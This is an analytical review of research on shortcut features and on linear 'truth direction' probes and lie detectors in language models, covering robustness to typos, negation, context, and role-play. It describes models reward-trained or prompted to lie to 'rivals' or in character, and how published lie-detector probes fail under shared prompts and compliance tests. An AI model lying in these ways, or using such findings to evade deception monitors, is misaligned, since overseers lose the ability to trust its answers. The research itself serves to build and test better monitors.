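| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 50.3 | 57.0 |

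The SAE method clearly does better for ResNet-50 when labels are scarce. It does worse for AlexNet, an older network, on Waterbirds. With only 100 test images per group, an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so the small differences could be due to chance.

High correlation shows only that a feature encodes the shortcut. The rise in worst-group accuracy after switching the features off is better evidence that the classifier used them, since the output layer doesn't change. But Ahsan and colleagues report no comparison with switching off a random 1%, and accuracy plateaued until they had switched off more than 70% of the features. The exact choice of features may therefore matter less than the ranking suggests.

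The method also worked when the labelled images, with and without the shortcut, all came from one class. With 25 images per group, ResNet-50 reached 74.3% on skin lesions and 81.8% on Waterbirds. Using a single class also keeps the label from influencing the correlation. But someone still has to know what the shortcut is. The procedure always finds a top 1% of features, even in a network that ignores the shortcut, so the ranking cannot test for reliance without the accuracy check that follows it.

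## Truth directions in language models when the wording or context changes

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a prompt can replace nearly half of a language model's active sparse features, even though the rest of the prompt still means the same thing. A representation of meaning should survive such changes, and researchers have tested whether the representation of truth does. In many language models, the hidden-layer representations of true and false statements form clusters that a linear probe can separate. Researchers call the probe's weight vector a truth direction, and some hope to use it to detect false answers.

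Truth probes trained on one kind of text often fail on another. One explanation is that the representation is brittle, so the clusters of true and false statements merge when the wording changes. Another is that the clusters stay apart but move, so the old probe reads the wrong direction. A third is that the probe learned some other feature that coincided with truth in the training data. The probe relies on that feature as a shortcut, but the language model may not.

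### Retraining the probe on altered text

A truth probe can fail on misspelt statements because the true and false clusters have merged or because they have moved. Training a new probe on those statements shows whether the representation still separates true from false. Suppose true statements lie at $(1,0)$ and false ones at $(-1,0)$, so a probe learns the weights $(1,0)$. If typing errors move the true statements to $(0,1)$ and the false ones to $(0,-1)$, the old probe scores every statement 0, but a new probe learns $(0,1)$ and separates them perfectly. If the errors instead move every statement to $(0,0)$, the old probe again scores every statement 0, and no new probe can separate them.

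Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, retrained more than 2,000 probes in this way. They used ten models from the Llama, OLMo and Gemma families and four main datasets. True-False contains simple statements about topics such as cities and animals. The other three, MMLU, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, contain questions, which the researchers joined to right or wrong answers. They altered the texts in five ways:

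- one to five typing errors;
- stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters;
- negation, which reverses the truth of a statement;
- the word order of Yoda, the *Star Wars* character;
- translation into French or Spanish.

To put these changes on one scale, they measured perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. For a text of $N$ tokens $u_1,\dots,u_N$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i\mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})\right).$$

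A text's perplexity is 10 if a model gives every token a probability of 1/10, and it rises to 40 if typing errors reduce that probability to 1/40. Perplexity is a proxy for distance from the training data, which most developers keep secret. For OLMo, whose training data is public, the altered texts with higher perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were rarer in training.

Two of the three methods, a linear probe and a small neural network, read the activations at the last token. The third, P(True), needs no training. The researchers ask the model whether the statement is correct and compare the probabilities of the two possible answers. They scored all three methods by AUC, which here is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one.

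For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC on unaltered True-False statements was at least 0.96 with each method. The AUC fell as perplexity rose, with standardised slopes of −0.43 and −0.46 for the trained probes and −0.64 for P(True). The small network's slopes were −1.76 on MMLU, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −0.46 on TruthfulQA. Since the AUC also fell for P(True), probe training cannot explain the whole decline.

The size of the slopes is hard to interpret. In a regression with one predictor, a slope standardised in the usual way equals the correlation and cannot be below −1, so Haller and colleagues must have scaled theirs differently. The slope also depends on which questions are used. For the same model and probe, it was −1.76 on 11 MMLU topics but −0.53 in a later comparison on the full set.

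Perplexity also does not reflect all of the damage. Translation lowered the AUC without measurably raising perplexity. Negation lowered P(True) but affected neither perplexity nor the retrained probes.

### Model size and correct answers

The effect of model size depends on the method, as the slopes on True-False show:

| Model | Small network | Linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.49 | −0.71 |
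| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.98 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.69 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.19 |

The largest Llama has the steepest decline with the trained probes but the gentlest with P(True). This may be because its representations have twice as many dimensions as the 8B model's, which makes it easier for a probe to overfit. If so, part of the steep decline comes from the probe, even though the researchers retrained it.

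For Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 on all four datasets, with a standard error of 0.00. This may not mean that the model's representations are robust, because a probe that stayed at chance throughout would give the same result. Haller and colleagues excluded the 1B Llama from their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUC started at only 0.59 and had little room to fall.

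The same problem affects their comparison of topics. MMLU's virology questions have a slope of only −0.05, but their AUC starts at 0.59. World history has a slope of −2.04 and sociology −0.57, with similar starting values of 0.83 and 0.80. But the history questions are more than ten times as long, so their steep slope may reflect length more than how well the model knows history.

Haller and colleagues measured the separation on only the MMLU questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in their original wording. The AUC was higher on these questions, but it fell at about the same rate, with slopes of −0.67 for both the small network and P(True), compared with −0.53 and −0.59 on the full set. A correct answer to the original question therefore does not indicate that the separation will survive a change of wording. The researchers did not check whether the model still answered the altered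 questions correctly, so the experiment does not show that a loss of separation predicts mistakes.

Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the brittleness. An error in a city's name can remove the fact being tested, and a good representation *should* then become less certain. The researchers also chose each probe's layer using unaltered text. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that probes can read truth from early layers for simple facts, but only from much later layers for arithmetic and counting, which take more steps. If misspelt text also takes more processing, a probe at a fixed layer could miss truth that becomes readable in a later one.

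### Changes of style in medical questions

A probe that still works without retraining is better evidence of stability than one that works after retraining, because both the clusters and the direction separating them must have survived. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) tested frozen probes on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 medical exam questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and had another language model rewrite them as textbook prose, a patient's question, a clinical note and informal chat. They trained the probes on the textbook versions.

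The AUC fell by about 0.10 on average in the other three styles, with the largest drop for clinical notes. It fell by only about 0.03 on medical specialties missing from the training data. It fell more on two other collections of exam questions, by 0.12 on MMLU's medical questions and 0.21 on MedMCQA, a set from Indian entrance exams. Differences in question format did not explain the drop on MedMCQA, so the frozen probe may have relied partly on some other property of the original dataset, such as how its wrong answers were written.

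These results conflict with a strong version of the brittleness claim. Clinical shorthand and internet slang look very different from a textbook, yet most of the separation remained along the same direction. The figures are slightly favourable because Mishra and colleagues used the test questions to pick the best layer for each style. They also come from natural rewriting, while Haller and colleagues' steepest changes involved text that few people would type.

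### Turning and stretching the direction

Added context can move a representation without merging the clusters. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured such movement in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement $k$ they instructed the model to support it in one prompt and refute it in another, and recorded the activations just before the answer. One of the two answers is true and the other false, and the truth vector is the difference:

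$$v_k=a_{k,\text{true}}-a_{k,\text{false}}.$$

They repeated this with a relevant passage in the prompt, such as a fact-checking article or the synopsis of a film. With $v_{k,c}$ for the vector with context and $v_{k,nc}$ for the one without, the turn and the relative magnitude are

$$\theta_k=\arccos\frac{v_{k,c}\cdot v_{k,nc}}{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert\,\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert},\qquad m_k=\frac{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert^2}.$$

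They computed both for every layer and averaged them over the statements. In early layers, the vectors with and without context were nearly perpendicular. They became much more similar in the middle layers, though never identical, and in later layers the angle either levelled off or grew again. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector more than passages that agreed.

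Context also usually lengthened the vector. In Llama's final layer, the average of $m$ ranged from 1.01 to 1.34 across the eight sets of statements, while Mistral's ranged from 0.85 to 1.18. Because the formula squares the lengths, a value of 1.34 means the vector was only about 16% longer.

A frozen probe can perform worse just because the truth direction rotates. Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.98, and the clusters of true and false statements are each Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. If a change of context rotates the truth direction by 60 degrees without changing the distance between the clusters, the separation along the old probe's direction halves, since $\cos 60^\circ=0.5$, and its AUC falls to about 0.85. A retrained probe would still reach 0.98.

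To test whether the meaning of the context mattered, the researchers replaced the relevant passages with five kinds of irrelevant text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other statements. In the two larger models, Llama and Mistral, the relevant passage turned the vector significantly more than the irrelevant text did in 51 of 80 comparisons. For Llama on political claims, the difference was 12 to 14 degrees. In the two smaller models, Qwen and SmolLM, the relevant passage turned the vector significantly more in only 11 of 80.

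Relevant passages increased the magnitude more than irrelevant ones in about two thirds of the comparisons for the larger models and 85% for the smaller ones. Adarsh and colleagues conclude that larger models distinguish relevant context mainly by direction and smaller ones by magnitude. Their data support the claim about smaller models better than the claim about larger ones, which show both effects about equally often. Four models from four different families are also too few to attribute the difference to size.

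It is less clear that these measures concern truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for any statement would change the sign of both its vectors, and the two minus signs would cancel in $\theta_k$ and $m_k$, so the results would be the same even if every label in the dataset were wrong. The formulas measure how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it. That difference does affect the output, since adding the average vector to the activations switched nearly all the answers in three of the four models.

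Adarsh and colleagues suggest using $\theta$ to monitor systems that look up documents before answering, where an unusual angle might reveal a passage that the model has ignored or that conflicts with its knowledge. However, $\theta$ correlated only weakly with changes in the probabilities of the model's answers. Magnitude correlated more strongly in some datasets, but not consistently. Legal texts also showed little difference between relevant and irrelevant passages, so a small angle does not necessarily mean that a passage is useless.

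### Truth and the prescribed answer

The third explanation for a failed probe is that it learned a substitute for truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* demonstrates this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could learn to measure either one.

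With rivals, the two labels are always opposite. Whatever scores the ally-trained probe gives, its AUCs against the two labels must satisfy

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{prescribed}}=1-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

Gemma 2 9B was trained by reinforcement learning until it answered every rival falsely. A probe trained only on ally conversations then had an AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival conversations, averaged over three training runs. The activations still encoded the truth, since reversing the probe's scores would recover the true bit almost perfectly. If the true and false clusters had merged, the AUC would have been near 0.5. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

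This comparison is limited partly because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled conversations with rivals, which someone monitoring a new model may not have. The probe might also just read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities. A mixed probe then stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a bit stated in the prompt was readable by layer 4. The late rise is evidence against simple copying, but the models lied less consistently in this version. Gemma gave false answers to 55% of rivals in a repeat run, and Qwen 2.5 14B, which showed the same pattern, gave false answers to 64%.

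Even a perfect probe does not show that the model uses the information. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at any strength tested.

Even retraining the probe can make the representation appear to change. The same paper tested 14 versions of the prompt that told Llama 3.1 8B how to treat rivals. When the probe was retrained on allies for each version, its AUC on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. The AUC of a single frozen probe ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one version, both probes classified new ally conversations perfectly, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. Since the activations were identical, that difference came entirely from the probes.

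The activations also changed between prompts, and from layer 16 onwards they changed more for rivals than for allies. A frozen probe is not always the better choice. One trained on stated bits scored 0.282 on inferred bits, while a retrained probe scored 1.000. Retraining therefore tests what the representation contains only if the new training data has correct labels for the context in question and truth doesn't coincide with something else in that context.

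### Negation as the same problem

A probe trained only on affirmative statements cannot distinguish truth from a feature that matches truth in affirmative statements but is its opposite in negated ones. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on sentences with "not". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes were almost perfect on affirmative sentences but had an AUC near 0 on negated ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both.

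Two directions explain the change. A general direction encodes truth regardless of how the sentence is worded, and a second direction reverses when the sentence is negated. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in deeper layers the general direction dominated. Researchers who examined only one layer could therefore conclude either that truth directions generalise or that they don't, depending on the layer they chose.

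Some of these failures also occur without a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the words of the statements. Their accuracy was close to chance on most truth datasets, so wording cannot explain most successful probes. But the word-based classifier trained on "larger than" statements had 0% accuracy on "smaller than" ones, because its cues reversed. A published probe had 7% accuracy on Llama 2 13B and 55% on the 70B version. The 13B result is about what a probe relying only on wording would get.

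Haller and colleagues' retrained probes scored no lower under negation, while their frozen probes scored near zero. This indicates that negation leaves the clusters separate and that the frozen probes had learned the wrong feature.

### Lie detectors and role-play

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight published probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Their dataset has 8,916 responses from three models to 1,486 questions. Each model answered every question once as a normal assistant, correctly, and once in character, incorrectly. The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts the normal assistant's answer, even when it fits the character.

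In this form, a detector could identify the false responses from the prompt alone, because only false responses follow an instruction to play a character. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character prompt, where a detector that relied on the prompt would fail.

They suspected three other features of coinciding with truth in the probes' training data, and built a test set for each in which the feature went with falsehood:

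- **Likelihood.** Earlier rounds of a quiz reward wrong answers, so the model finds the next wrong answer more probable.
- **The character's belief.** The model plays someone who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13 but need not say so.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. "(13)" is right but breaks the instruction, while "[11]" is wrong but follows it.

The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B and lists each probe by its training data. The fifth row is an earlier probe that the researchers adapted to chat, and the last row is their new probe.

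| Training data | Own prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| True and false replies to one prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
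| Simple facts in chat form | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Simple facts plus forced false answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the published probes looked good when each answer kept its own prompt, but two of those shown fell below chance when both answers had the same prompt. On the compliance test, every published probe but one ranked the wrong, obedient answers higher. The exception ranked wrong answers higher on the belief test and when each answer kept its own prompt. Text that the model had not written was not the main problem, since the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.99 when both answers followed the normal assistant's prompt.

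These tests do not explain well which probes fail on role-play. The probe trained on true and false replies to one prompt had the worst compliance score in the table, yet it separated true from false answers well under a shared character prompt. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests but scored only 0.17 under a shared prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge that other confounding features probably remain.

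Their change to the training data is stronger evidence. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" when the correct answer was yes, and labelled the disobedient but correct answer as true. In part of the training data, the true answer was therefore neither the obedient nor the likely one. Under a shared prompt, the AUC rose from 0.89 to 0.98 on Llama, and the same approach gave 0.99 instead of 0.22 on Gemma 4. An ablation on Llama showed that the gain did not depend on the extra topic these questions introduced. The perfect compliance score is weaker evidence, because the new training examples closely resemble that test.

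A linear probe can thus recover the correct answer even when the model contradicts it in character, so merged clusters cannot be the general explanation for these failures. But the new probe is less reliable for some characters. On Gemma 3 27B, it scored only 0.69 for a wizard from the Harry Potter world.

### An experiment that separates the explanations

Retraining distinguishes merged clusters from the other two explanations, but a moved direction and a wrongly chosen feature can both leave a retrained probe with a high AUC. To separate those two, one needs examples in the new context where truth and the suspected substitute vary independently. For instance, true and false answers could each obey the instruction half the time. The old probe can then be scored against both labels:

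| Explanation | Old probe, scored for truth | Retrained probe, scored for truth | Old probe, scored for the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters merged | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | near 0.5 |
| Direction moved | lower than before | high | near 0.5 |
| Wrong feature learned | near 0.5 | high | high |

The secret-bit game does not quite meet this condition. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe that tracks the prescribed answer gives the same scores as a truth direction that has reversed. The mixed probe could have helped to distinguish the two, but the paper did not keep its scores on new ally conversations, so it does not show that a single direction works for both allies and rivals. The tests of von Klinski and colleagues also make truth and the substitute exact opposites. Their evidence that a probe follows something other than truth is stronger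 than their evidence of what it follows.

Haller and colleagues' retrained probes suggest that typing errors and stray punctuation do reduce the separation between true and false statements. The evidence would be stronger if they had retrained probes at every layer and removed statements whose key facts had become unreadable. Comparing those probes with a frozen probe on the same statements would then show how much of the frozen probe's failure came from reduced separation and how much came from movement of the clusters.
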